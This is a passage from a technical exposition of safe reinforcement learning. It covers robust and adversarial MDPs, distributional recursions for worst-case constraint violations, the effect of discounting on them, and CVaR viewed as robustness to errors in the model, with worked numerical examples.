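The disturbance comes second, so it can respond to the agent's action. Suppose ice can carry the braking car up to half a metre further in each second that it moves. From 3 m/s the car takes two seconds to brake, so in the worst case it needs 4 m to stop instead of 3 m. A car 3.5 m from the line would stop half a metre short of it without the ice, but with the ice it can cross the line by half a metre, so V is +0.5.

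For large problems, researchers train a second policy to choose the disturbances while the first learns to resist them. Ganai and colleagues describe this kind of training for a small robot car, and Rao and colleagues use it in their experiments.

An adversary that picks each disturbance outright is a harsh assumption if the real doubt concerns probabilities. A robust MDP allows the transition probabilities p for each state and action to be any member of a set P(s, a). For accumulated cost, the robust Bellman equation is

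V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γ max_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

The next state is still random, but it is drawn from the least favourable distribution in P(s, a). The update is still a contraction, because the ordinary Bellman update is a contraction under every permitted p, and taking the largest average over these cannot widen the gap between two guesses. In the extreme case, P(s, a) contains every distribution over the reachable states. The worst of these puts all its probability on the worst state, which is equivalent to an adversary choosing the next state directly.

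This recursion accounts for the harm that a tighter budget missed in Lobel and Parr's two-state example. If P(s, a) allows a slip with probability up to 0.01 at each step, the robust value equals the true cost of 49.7.

The equation treats every P(s, a) separately, so the choice of probabilities for one state and action places no restriction on the choice for another. This condition is known as rectangularity. Suppose a robot must cross two bridges, one of them icy, and nobody knows which. The chance of an accident is 0.05 on the icy bridge and 0.01 on the dry one, and the robot continues after an accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.06 in either case. A rectangular set can't represent the fact that only one bridge is icy, so the recursion assumes ice on both and returns 0.10. This overestimate is cautious, but it may rule out a trip that is acceptable under every model the designer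 considers possible. Without rectangularity, the worst probabilities at one bridge depend on those at the other, and the recursion no longer gives the exact worst case.

### The guarantee and its price

The guarantee follows from the adversarial equation. If V(s) ≤ 0, then s is within bounds, and some action leads to another state with V ≤ 0 under every disturbance in D. By choosing such an action at every step, the agent stays safe forever, without any estimate of how likely the disturbances are. A robust MDP gives a similar guarantee, but only about the true expected cost, which is at most V if the true probabilities lie in the set.

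Both guarantees depend on a disturbance set that somebody has to specify. If D covers winds up to 10 m/s, V gives no guarantee at 11 m/s. Ganai and colleagues describe methods that infer the set from observed motion with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that attaches an uncertainty range to each prediction. This makes the set less arbitrary, but it also makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the set contains the true disturbances with 95% confidence, the guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

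Planning against a larger set of disturbances is safer but restricts the agent more. Ganai and colleagues concede that preparing for the worst disturbance can make behaviour excessively conservative, and at the extreme the safe set is empty. Defenders can reply that a filter restricts the agent only near the boundary of the safe set. The race-car tests of Wang and colleagues partly support this, although they concern cautious estimates of the safe set, not large disturbance sets. One learned filter had a false-unsafe rate of 37% relative to the grid solution. Yet the car passed an average of 90 gates along the track with that filter, against 80 with the grid solution, and crashed with neither. Caution did not reduce performance in these tests, but it might in a narrow doorway or a crowded street.

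The most damaging objection is that the proof requires the exact function V, and a neural network only approximates it. Wang and colleagues state that learned certificates carry no guarantee, and Rao and colleagues say the same of their own method when it uses networks instead of tables. The errors can be small. In the race-car test, critics trained with the discounted update had false-safe rates of 1.45% or 0.22%, depending on how the network received the car's position. But a guarantee against every disturbance must hold even in the states where the network is wrong.

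The usual reply is to verify the network after training. One method simulates runs from random starting states in the learned safe set and counts the failures. If more than 1% of the set were unsafe, the chance of seeing no failures in about 2,300 runs would be roughly one in ten billion. For a more realistic race car, Wang and colleagues ran a million two-second simulations per network and certified between 21% and 51% of the drivable region at that 1% level. Such guarantees are useful but probabilistic, and they apply only to the chosen distribution of starting states and a short horizon in a simulator. Other methods keep the worst-case guarantee by bounding how much the network or the motion can vary between checked points. They need known dynamics or extra assumptions about the network's smoothness, which are often missing in the problems that made learning necessary.

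## Propagating the whole distribution

Planning against the worst case makes no use of probabilities. A designer who knows how likely each next state is will want to use that knowledge, and the simplest way is to put an average inside the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = max{ h(s), E[ V(S′) ] }

Here S′ is the random next state. The agent follows a fixed policy, so the formula has no minimum over actions.

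Suppose the agent is in a state with h = −1, and the worst violation from the next state onward will be −3 or +1 with equal probability. These average −1, so V(s) = max{−1, −1} = −1, which suggests a safety margin of 1. But half of all runs reach +1 and break the constraint, while in the other half the worst level is the present −1. The true expected worst violation is therefore 0.

### An average of averages

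The error always has the same sign. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages:

E[ max{h, X} ] ≥ max{ h, E[X] }

The averaged recursion can therefore understate the expected worst violation but never overstate it.

Taking the average last, with V(s) = E[ max{h(s), V(S′)} ], correctly gives 0 in the example, the average of −1 and +1. But this fix works for only one step. If a state with h = −3 lies between the first state and the random event, the formula correctly gives that middle state the average of −3 and +1, which is −1. The first state now has only one successor, so the formula gives it max{−1, −1} = −1 again, although half the runs still reach +1.

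No other formula for combining averages would work either. If the middle state always led to a worst violation of −1, its value would still be −1, but the expected worst violation from the first state would now be −1 instead of 0, so the formula would have to give two different answers for the same input. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, reach the same conclusion for costs in general, that the expected maximum cost at a state does not follow from the expected maximum costs of its successors.

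In *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) set out to compute the expected maximum reward along a run, but their derivation replaces the future maximum with its mean before comparing it with the present reward. They correctly prove that the resulting update is a contraction, but when outcomes are random, the update generally converges to something other than the expected maximum.

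*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that the error can change which policy an agent chooses. Its example uses rewards but works equally well with costs. A risky policy and a steady policy both begin with a cost of 6. The risky policy then incurs 12 or 0, and the steady policy 9 or 7, with equal probability. The expected maximum cost is 9 for the risky policy and 8 for the steady one. The averaged recursion gives 6 and 8, so an agent minimising it would choose the risky policy.

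Rao and colleagues put an average in the same place in their discounted safety critic. This average has no effect if the dynamics are deterministic once the adversary has picked its disturbance. If the dynamics are still random, Jensen's inequality makes the safety values too optimistic, even when the critic has fully converged.

Both Veviurko and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by adding the largest level so far, y, to the state. In undiscounted form, the recursion is

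V(s, y) = E[ V(S′, max{y, h(s)}) ]

where V(s, y) is the expected value of the larger of y and the worst violation from s onward. In the example, the agent arrives at the random event with y = −1, so the outcomes −3 and +1 count as −1 and +1 and average to 0. The recursion is exact because it takes every maximum before any average.

The critic must now learn a value for every combination of state s and y. For a given state, these values contain as much information as the probability distribution of M. If y rises slightly, the larger of y and M rises with it only on runs where M is at most y, so the slope of V(s, y) in y is the probability that M is at most y. The critic might as well learn the distribution directly.

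### Two equations for random quantities

For a fixed policy, the accumulated cost and the worst violation from state s satisfy

Z(s) = c(s) + γ Z(S′)

M(s) = max{ h(s), M(S′) }

The equals sign here means equality in distribution, which means that both sides take the same values with the same probabilities. To sample the right-hand side, one draws a next state, draws an outcome from that state's distribution, and then either adds the present cost to the outcome or takes the larger of the outcome and the present level.

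In the opening example, the future outcomes −3 and +1 become −1 and +1, each with probability ½. A designer can read the mean (0), the failure probability (0.5) and the CVaR at level 0.05 (+1) from this distribution.

The equation for Z works the same way. Suppose a step costs 1 and γ = 0.9. With probability 0.7 the agent moves to a harmless state with no further cost, and with probability 0.3 it moves to a risky state from which Z is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Then Z(s) is 1 with probability 0.85 and 10 with probability 0.15. Its mean is 2.35, the same value the ordinary Bellman equation gives, because expectation is linear. The distribution therefore adds detail about accumulated cost but isn't needed to compute its mean, whereas it is needed to compute the mean of the worst violation.

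*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the Z equation to model safety costs. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that any summary of a run that can be computed one reward at a time, such as a sum, maximum, minimum, mean or variance, has its own distributional Bellman equation. They recommend estimating the distribution when the goal is an expected maximum, though their experiments mostly concern rewards.

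The distribution of Z can be harder to store than that of M. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, track a distribution made of atoms, single values that each carry some probability. Each update for Z shrinks and shifts the atoms of every possible successor state and pools them. With two successors per state, one atom can become over a million in twenty updates. Practical algorithms therefore follow each update with a projection, which replaces the resulting distribution with one that has a fixed number of atoms. The undiscounted M needs no projection if h takes only a few values, because the maximum of those values is always one of them.

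*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea of a recursion for distributions to work by Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988. According to Achab and Neu, Morimura and colleagues introduced the distributional operator in 2010 as an update of cumulative distribution functions, which give P(Z ≤ z) for every z. Marc Bellemare and colleagues restated it with random variables in 2017, and Rowland and colleagues with probability measures in 2018.

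Morimura's group wanted algorithms that were sensitive to risk, while the 2017 work aimed to learn better by predicting more. Its agent learned distributions with 51 atoms and outscored earlier agents on many Atari video games. That success made the method popular, and Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) wrote a textbook on it, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. But the agent still chose its actions by the means of the distributions, so its scores are evidence that networks can learn useful distributions, but little evidence that the tails are accurate enough for safety.

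### One threshold at a time

The equation for M has a simpler form. The larger of h(s) and M(S′) exceeds a threshold z exactly when at least one of them does. Hence

P( M(s) > z ) = 1 if h(s) > z, and otherwise the average of P( M(S′) > z ) over next states

The same z appears on both sides, so each threshold is a separate problem of finding the probability of ever reaching a state whose level is above z. At z = 0, this is the failure probability.

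Call the state in the opening example s, and add an earlier state r with h = −2. From r, the agent moves to s with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a safe state where it stays at h = −3 forever. The exceedance probabilities are as follows.

| Threshold z | P(M(s) > z) | P(M(r) > z) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At z = 0, for instance, the value for r is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. The differences between rows give the distribution of M(r), which is −2 with probability 0.8, −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 with probability 0.1, so its mean is −1.6. The averaged recursion gives −2 for r, which suggests a comfortable margin even though one run in ten ends in a violation.

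With a single threshold, the present level counts only as 0 or 1, so averaging does no harm, as with the binary safety operator. *RECREG* (2026), which replaces risky actions with those of a recovery policy, uses this by defining its cost so that the expected maximum over a finite horizon equals the probability of a violation under the recovery policy. It then only has to compare this probability with the risk allowed at that step to decide whether an action is acceptable.

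A designer who cares only whether a violation occurs therefore needs the distribution of M only at the threshold z = 0. Other thresholds matter when some violations are worse than others, or when the designer wants to know how close safe runs come to the boundary.

Accumulated cost doesn't split up in this way. Its exceedance probability satisfies

P( Z(s) > z ) = E[ P( Z(S′) > (z − c(s))/γ ) ]

so the threshold moves at every step. With c(s) = 1 and γ = 0.9, the probability of exceeding 5.5 now depends on the probability of exceeding 5 from the next state, and that depends on yet another threshold one step later. Even to find the probability of exceeding a single budget, one generally needs the distribution at many other budgets.

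### Why the updates converge

To compute these distributions, one starts with a guess at every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The update must be a contraction for the usual convergence argument to apply. For worst violations this requires a discount, and the simplest choice is to carry over the scalar form from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

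M(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), M(S′) }

The proof uses the maximal Wasserstein distance, which is the largest Wasserstein distance between two guesses across all states. If this distance is D and both guesses are given the same next state, then by definition we can pair the outcomes under one guess with those under the other so that paired outcomes differ by at most D on average.

The update turns an outcome m into c + γm for accumulated cost, and into (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, m} for the worst violation. Adding the same constant to two outcomes leaves the gap between them unchanged, and multiplying both by γ multiplies the gap by γ. Taking the maximum of each with h preserves the gap if both outcomes are above h, narrows it if only one is, and closes it if neither is. Both maps are therefore γ-Lipschitz, meaning that they turn any gap g into a gap of at most γg.

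Paired outcomes therefore differ by at most γD on average after the update, whichever next state occurs. The best pairing does at least this well, so the new maximal distance is at most γD. Repeated updates converge to the same collection of distributions from any starting guess.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* proved the result for accumulated rewards, drawing on work by Rösler from 1992. Tang and colleagues consider a more general class and leave contraction in the random case to future work. The pairing argument proves it for any one-step map that shrinks gaps by a fixed factor. The argument assumes that both guesses follow the same policy, and contraction can fail when the update also chooses actions.

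The choice of distance matters for safety. If two distributions are within Wasserstein distance ε, their means differ by at most ε and their CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α. An error of 0.1 in the distribution can therefore cause an error of 2 in CVaR at level 0.05, but the CVaR error still goes to zero as the updates continue.

A small error in the estimated distribution can cause a large error in the failure probability. If the worst violation is certain to be −0.001, the failure probability is 0, but if it is certain to be +0.001, the failure probability is 1. The same problem arises with accumulated cost. If an agent stays forever in a state without costs, the guesses Z = 0 and Z = 1 become 0 and γᵏ after k updates. The distance between them shrinks steadily, but the probability that Z exceeds 0 is still 0 under the first guess and 1 under the second. For this reason, *A Distributional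 Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* notes that its update is not a contraction in the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of exceeding any threshold.

### Without a discount

Without a discount, the equation for M has too many solutions, as does its scalar version. On a safe loop, where the agent never leaves a state with h = −1, every distribution with no probability below −1 satisfies the equation, including one that assigns a 30% probability to a violation of +5.

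*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) studies the yes-or-no version of this problem, where the update is also not a contraction and lacks a unique solution. To avoid false solutions, its method uses states that the designer knows are safe.

With a known model, the grid solvers' remedy of starting from M₀(s) = h(s) also works for distributions. After k updates, Mₖ is the worst violation over the present and the next k steps. These finite-horizon distributions rise towards the true one because looking further ahead can never lower the maximum.

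The limit is also the smallest solution. Any solution N is at least h at every state, because it is a maximum that includes h. Applying the update to both sides preserves this inequality and leaves N unchanged, so N is at least every Mₖ and therefore at least their limit. On the safe loop, the iteration starts at −1 and stays there.

The updates no longer have a guaranteed rate of convergence. If each step has a 0.001 probability of failure, failure is eventually certain, but after 1,000 updates the computed probability is only 63%. Stopping early therefore underestimates the risk of eventual failure, although the result is still the correct probability of failure within the number of steps computed.

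Zhang and colleagues run into a related problem when an agent chooses its route. After a run has incurred its largest cost, any loop with smaller costs adds no further penalty, so the agent may circle forever without reaching its goal. They impose a time limit to prevent this.

### Shrinking the values or stopping the run

Discounting restores a unique solution, but it also changes what the distribution describes. The recursion in the convergence proof shrinks values, by mixing some of the present level into every outcome. Another approach leaves the levels alone and ends the run at random. After each step the run stops with probability 1 − γ, and M is the worst level reached before it stops. The distributional equation becomes

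M(s) = h(s) with probability 1 − γ, and max{ h(s), M(S′) } with probability γ

For the thresholds this means

P( M(s) > z ) = 1 if h(s) > z, and otherwise γ E[ P( M(S′) > z ) ]

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, develop the yes-or-no case for agents that must adapt to new tasks. They write the recursion in terms of the probability of staying safe, and prove that the update is a contraction whose fixed point is exactly the probability that no violation occurs before the random end of the run. The same reasoning applies to every threshold, so with random stopping the errors in all exceedance probabilities shrink by a factor of γ at each update. This includes the error in the failure probability, which the Wasserstein argument could not bound.

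A third option is to multiply the future maximum by γ before comparing it with the current value, so that M(s) = max{ h(s), γ M(S′) }. El-Hajj and colleagues used the scalar version to keep the sign of the safety value exact. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, presents a formulation that also yields a contraction.

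To compare these options, suppose half of all runs stay at h = −1 forever, while the other half stay at −1 for seven steps and then remain at +1. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has the following values.

| Recursion | Probability of a value above 0 | Value on runs that reach +1 |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.5 | +1 |
| Mixing in the present level | 0 | −0.04 |
| Multiplying the future by γ | 0.5 | +0.48 |
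| Random stopping | 0.24 | +1 |

Mixing in the present level moves the failing half of the distribution below zero, so the failure probability drops from 0.5 to 0. A designer who treats the upper tail of this distribution as a tail of real violations can be badly misled, even after perfect convergence. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses this form to train a critic's quantiles.

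Multiplying the future by γ gets the failure probability right but understates how severe the violation is. It also causes a convergence problem on the safe loop, where an initial guess of +5 becomes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. The guess approaches zero without reaching it, so the computed failure probability stays at 1 after any number of updates. Starting from h avoids this.

Random stopping is the easiest to interpret. Its levels keep their original units, and each exceedance probability refers to an event that one could count in simulation. For example, 0.24 is the probability that a run fails before it stops, and this probability falls smoothly as the violation moves further away.

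*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a discounted probability of this kind combines how likely a violation is with how soon it comes, so it still isn't the probability of ever failing. With γ = 0.9, a certain violation seven steps ahead and a 53% chance of one at the next step both have a discounted probability of 0.48. Fontanari and colleagues similarly criticize SQRL, an earlier safety critic, because its discount makes its output a discounted risk instead of a probability of failure.

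A designer can partly undo the mixture. A violation within H steps contributes at least γᴴ times its probability, so the chance of failing within H steps is at most the discounted value divided by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.01 means the chance of failing within 100 steps is at most about 2.7%. The bound is conservative, and it becomes useless when H is much longer than the typical run.

Shrinking and stopping are not equivalent, even when the dynamics are deterministic, although several authors interpret γ in the mixed form as the probability that a run continues. Take a run with levels −1, −3 and then +1 forever, again with γ = 0.9. It reaches +1 with probability 0.81 and otherwise has a worst level of −1, so the expected worst level before stopping is 0.62. The mixed form instead gives 0.6 for the second state and −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.44 for the first.

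The discrepancy again comes from averaging. At each step, the mixed form replaces the random choice between stopping and continuing with its average, then applies the next maximum to that average. The two results agree if the levels never fall during a run, as in the seven-step example, where random stopping also gives a mean of −0.04 on the failing runs. They differ when a run passes through a safer state before it fails.

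*λ-Reachability* also distinguishes between shrinking values and randomly dropping the estimate of the future. Its update does the second, but it still learns a single number for each state. When the recorded stretches are long, most of the maximum comes from levels the agent actually encountered, and the averaging happens after the maximum is taken. This leaves less room for the averaging failure, but the mean would still be 0 whether every run ended at 0 or half ended at +1 and the rest averaged −1.

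### Continuous time

Similar equations exist for systems that move continuously. If the state x drifts with velocity μ under random noise of size σ, and cost accrues at a rate c, then the cumulative distribution function F(x, z) = P(Z ≤ z) satisfies

μ · ∇F − ( c + z log γ ) ∂F/∂z + ½ Tr( σᵀ ∇²F σ ) = 0

This is the distributional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. The first term accounts for the drift, the middle term is the continuous version of the moving threshold for Z, and the last term accounts for the noise. The equation for the undiscounted M has no middle term because its threshold is fixed, so for each z one only has to solve for the probability of reaching the region where h > z.

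A computer can't store a whole function of z at every state, so Alhosh, Wiltzer and Meger (2025), in *Tractable Representations for Convergent Approximation of Distributional HJB Equations*, represent the distribution by N quantiles. If the quantiles are exact, the cumulative probabilities are off by at most 1/(2N), or 0.01 with fifty quantiles. They prove that the error in the equation goes to zero as N grows, and conclude that minimising this error will produce a close approximation. The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion, because it shows that good approximations nearly satisfy the equation but not that every near-solution is a good approximation.

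Their proof also assumes that the distribution has no jumps. Safety costs often violate this assumption. On the delivery robot's route A, for example, 98% of trips have a cost of exactly zero.

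## Does guarding against bad outcomes guard against a wrong model?

Optimising CVaR protects an agent against some errors in its model but not others. If the nominal model understates the chance of an accident, so does any distribution of Z computed from it. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds a learning method on CVaR, treats it as well established that optimising CVaR protects against model errors. We can tell which errors it protects against by writing CVaR another way.

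### CVaR as a worst-case average

The dual form of CVaR is

CVaR_α(Z) = max E[ ξ Z ], over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Each outcome has a weight ξ that multiplies its probability, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the total probability at 1. CVaR at level α is therefore the largest expected cost an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/α.

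The adversary does best by applying the full factor to the costliest outcomes first. Once it has covered the worst fraction α of cases, their new probabilities add up to 1, so all other cases get probability 0. The reweighted average is then the average of the worst fraction α, which was the original definition.

On the delivery robot's route A, an accident costs 50 and has probability 0.02. At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply this probability by 20, which raises it to 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for clean trips. The expected cost becomes 0.4 × 50 = 20, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. Route B always costs 1, so reweighting can't change its expected cost.

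### From reweighted outcomes to wrong models

A wrong model is also a reweighting. Suppose that, for a fixed policy, the true model gives no trajectory more than K times its nominal probability. The true distribution is then one that the adversary could have chosen at level 1/K, so

E_true[Z] ≤ nominal CVaR at level 1/K

The true CVaR has a similar bound. To compute it at level β, one multiplies the true probabilities by up to 1/β, and the true probabilities are already up to K times the nominal ones. The combined factor is at most K/β, so

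true CVaR at level β ≤ nominal CVaR at level β/K

If the true accident rate on route A is 0.05 instead of 0.02, then K = 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The nominal CVaR at level 1/2.5 = 0.4 is 0.02 × 50 / 0.4 = 2.5, which equals the true expected cost. The true CVaR at level 0.05 and the nominal CVaR at level 0.05/2.5 = 0.02 are both 50, so both bounds hold with equality in this example.

Both bounds hold for any quantity that the trajectory determines, including the worst violation M, whose CVaR Chapman and colleagues use to define safe sets. But the guarantee can be weaker than it looks, because M can be negative and wide margins on some runs can then offset violations on others. Suppose M is +0.1 with probability 0.04 and −1 otherwise. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is (0.04 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1) / 0.05 = −0.12, which meets a requirement that the CVaR be at most 0. With K = 20, the true probability of a violation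 could still be 0.8, with a true expected M of −0.12. A designer can prevent this offsetting by applying CVaR to the larger of M and 0.

Tightening an expected-cost budget gives the same kind of guarantee, because the true expected cost is at most K times the nominal one if costs are never negative. The CVaR bound is never looser than K times the mean, since CVaR at level α is at most the mean divided by α, as *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves. It can be much tighter. For route B with K = 20, the CVaR bound is 1, while K times the mean is 20. The advantage disappears for yes-or-no failures. If a failure has cost 1 and probability p below α, its CVaR is p/α, so limiting the CVaR is the same as tightening the limit on p.

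### How many steps the guarantee covers

A trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The policy is the same under both models, so the action probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. If no transition is more than 1 + ε times as likely as the model predicts, then K is at most (1 + ε)ᵀ after T steps. The bound on the true expected cost applies as long as (1 + ε)ᵀ is at most 1/α.

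| Error per transition | Steps covered at α = 0.05 | Steps covered at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 301 | 462 |
| 5% | 61 | 94 |
| 10% | 31 | 48 |

Lowering α adds relatively few steps to the bound's coverage, because the number of steps covered grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In tasks that never end, K can grow without limit, but with discounting one can apply the bound to the first T steps and add γᵀ c_max/(1 − γ), the most that later steps can add to the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and errors of 1%, CVaR at level 0.05 covers the first 301 steps, and the later steps add at most 4.9.

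The model's errors need not be spread evenly across the steps. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR at level 1/η equals the worst expected cost when the transition probabilities can be multiplied by any factors whose product along every trajectory is at most η. They describe η as a budget that an adversary choosing the factors divides among the steps. With η = 20, one transition can be twenty times as likely as predicted if the other factors along the trajectory multiply to at most 1.

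*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) makes explicit that the equality holds in general only if the changed probabilities can depend on the whole history. Suppose a robot passes two hazards, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.5, and its state at the second doesn't record what happened at the first. At α = 0.75, the CVaR is (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 1.33. The adversary reaches this figure by making the second hazard certain if the first did no harm and leaving it at 0.5 otherwise. A real modelling error would usually give each hazard one wrong probability, regardless of what happened at the other, and the worst expected cost from such an error within the same budget is 1.17. The CVaR is still a valid upper bound on that cost, but not a tight one.

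It is also unclear whether errors in real models obey such a budget. A NIPS reviewer of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* called the limit on the product unintuitive and asked whether it had any realistic interpretation or only helped the mathematics. Chow and colleagues replied that if the sizes of the errors are independent and random, standard statistics can bound their sum along a trajectory. They conceded that connecting their own budget to a statistical model of the errors needed further work.

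The problem is that the budget must hold on every trajectory, even one where all the errors point the same way. Another risk measure, the entropic value at risk, limits an average instead. It is the largest expected cost over all models whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model is at most log(1/α). This divergence is the average, under the changed model, of the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's changed probability to its nominal probability. Grand-Clément writes the divergence as a sum of expected divergences, one for each step.

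The average budget covers many more steps. If every transition probability is within 5% of the truth in both directions, the divergence per step is at most 0.05² = 0.0025. The limit at α = 0.05 is log 20, or about 3.0, so the budget covers nearly 1,200 steps instead of 61. But the measure is more pessimistic at the same level, at about 43 for route A compared with a CVaR of 20.

### A fresh budget at every step

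One can also apply CVaR at each step instead of to the whole trajectory:

V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γ CVaR_α( V(S′) ) }

Osogami proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) that, over a finite horizon without discounting, this is equivalent to a robust MDP in which each transition can have up to 1/α times its nominal probability. The proof applies the dual form at every step. The adversary now gets a factor of 1/α at each step, so a trajectory of T steps can become up to (1/α)ᵀ times as likely.

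Applying CVaR at every step can give a much larger value than applying it once to the total. Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each with a 0.05 chance of a scrape that costs 1, and continues after a scrape. The expected total is 0.5. CVaR at level 0.05 of the total is 2.25, since the worst 5% of runs mostly have two or three scrapes. Applying CVaR at every step gives each scrape probability 1, so the total is 10, although the nominal probability of ten scrapes in a row is about one in ten trillion. Chow and colleagues call the per-step version very conservative.

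Later work extended the equivalence. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, derive a Bellman equation for a broad class of per-step risk measures with unbounded costs, and connect it to robust planning over sets of distributions. Grand-Clément shows that the update is a contraction for finite discounted problems. Osogami generalised the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at several levels. Such an average can multiply the probability of severe outcomes by a large factor and still leave milder ones some probability, whereas a single CVaR with a small α can ignore the milder ones completely. He also covered a risk measure based on the average of an exponential of the cost, for which the adversary has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

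A per-step value can't generally be read from the distribution of Z, because it also depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Take a harm with cost 1 and probability 0.0025. If a single random event decides whether it happens, its CVaR at level 0.05 is 0.05. If it requires two events in a row, each with probability 0.05, the distribution of Z is the same, but the per-step value is 1. After the first event, the harm has probability 0.05, so the CVaR at that point is 1. The first event also has probability 0.05, so applying CVaR again gives 1. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the plain mean and the worst case are the only measures in CVaR's class that don't depend on timing in this way.

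The comparison changes if the designer chooses α to match the model's error. When every true transition probability is within a factor of 1.05 of the modeled one, the designer can use α = 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95 at each step, and the guarantee holds for any number of steps. Suppose a robot's modeled chance of failure is 0.001 at each of 61 steps, or 5.9% in total. The per-step bound on the true failure probability is 6.2%. The trajectory version needs α = 0.05 to cover the same errors, and because 5.9% is more than 5%, its bound is 100%. The trajectory version is better suited to cases where one or two transitions may be badly wrong and nobody knows which.

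The per-step version isn't always more cautious, even at the same α. For the same robot over ten steps with α = 0.05, it gives a failure probability of 18.3%, while CVaR over the whole trajectory gives 19.9%. The trajectory adversary can multiply the chance of failure at a late step by more than 20, because it has already made survival up to that step less likely.

### Two numbers per state

Achab and Neu found a robust MDP inside a distributional Bellman update. Their method works with rewards, but it carries over to costs. For each state and action it stores two numbers, the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases and the average in the remaining 1 − α. An update proceeds as follows:

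1. Collect both numbers from every possible successor, with probabilities α and 1 − α times the probability of reaching it.
2. Multiply each by γ and add the immediate cost.
3. Sort the results, and average the worst fraction α and the rest separately.

The last step projects the result onto the closest distribution with two atoms of probability α and 1 − α, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared movements. Achab and Neu prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ. At its fixed point, the weighted average of the two numbers is the ordinary value function.

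The robust interpretation splits every state into a bad copy and a good copy, which the agent cannot tell apart. An adversary chooses the transitions between copies under two conditions. First, the transitions must average to the nominal model when the bad copies have weight α and the good copies have weight 1 − α. Second, from a bad copy, the chance of moving to the next state's bad copy must be at least α/(1 − α) times the chance of moving to its good copy. The stored number for the worst fraction is then the largest expected cost from the bad copy over all permitted transitions. The theorem requires all actions the policy might take in a state to share the same two stored numbers, which is true of every deterministic policy.

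This robustness differs from the kind one wants against a faulty simulator. The adversary decides which runs are unlucky, but the nominal probabilities still hold across the two copies. Achab and Neu also prove that the stored number never exceeds the true CVaR of the accumulated cost, so the guarantee for K = 1/α does not apply to it.

Suppose a depot sends the robot along route A or route B with equal probability, and ignore the discount. At α = 0.05, the stored numbers are 20 and 0 for route A, and 1 and 1 for route B. The update at the depot treats the worst 5% of cases as 2.5% at 20 and 2.5% at 1, which gives 10.5. The actual CVaR is (0.01 × 50 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 10.8. The update is too low because the stored 20 already averages route A's accidents with some accident-free trips. Now suppose the depot actually sent 20% of trips along route A and all of them ended in accidents. No trajectory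 would be more than 20 times as likely as predicted, but the expected cost would be 10.8, above the stored 10.5.

Achab and Neu point out that applying several distributional updates between projections can make the gap arbitrarily small. This requires more atoms between projections, so the method loses some of its efficiency.

### Harm that the model rules out

Reweighting cannot give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model, since any multiple of zero is zero. Osogami's definition and Grand-Clément's both explicitly restrict the adversary to outcomes that have positive probability under that model.

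In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, the slip into the costly state has probability 0 under the nominal model. Z is always 0 under that model, so its CVaR is 0 at every level α, even as α goes to 0 and CVaR approaches the largest possible value of Z. The true expected cost, however, is 49.7.

In the extreme case of a deterministic simulator, a deterministic policy has only one possible trajectory from a given starting state, so CVaR at any level α equals the expected cost. Replacing an expected-cost constraint with a CVaR constraint then adds no protection. Adding random disturbances to the simulator can help, but only against events that the disturbances can produce.

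Giving an event a tiny probability in the nominal model is better than giving it none, but the designer may still need a very small α. If the nominal slip probability in the two-state example were one in a million, the true rate of 0.01 would be 10,000 times higher. The designer would then need α = 0.0001 and a reliable estimate of the one-in-a-million probability.

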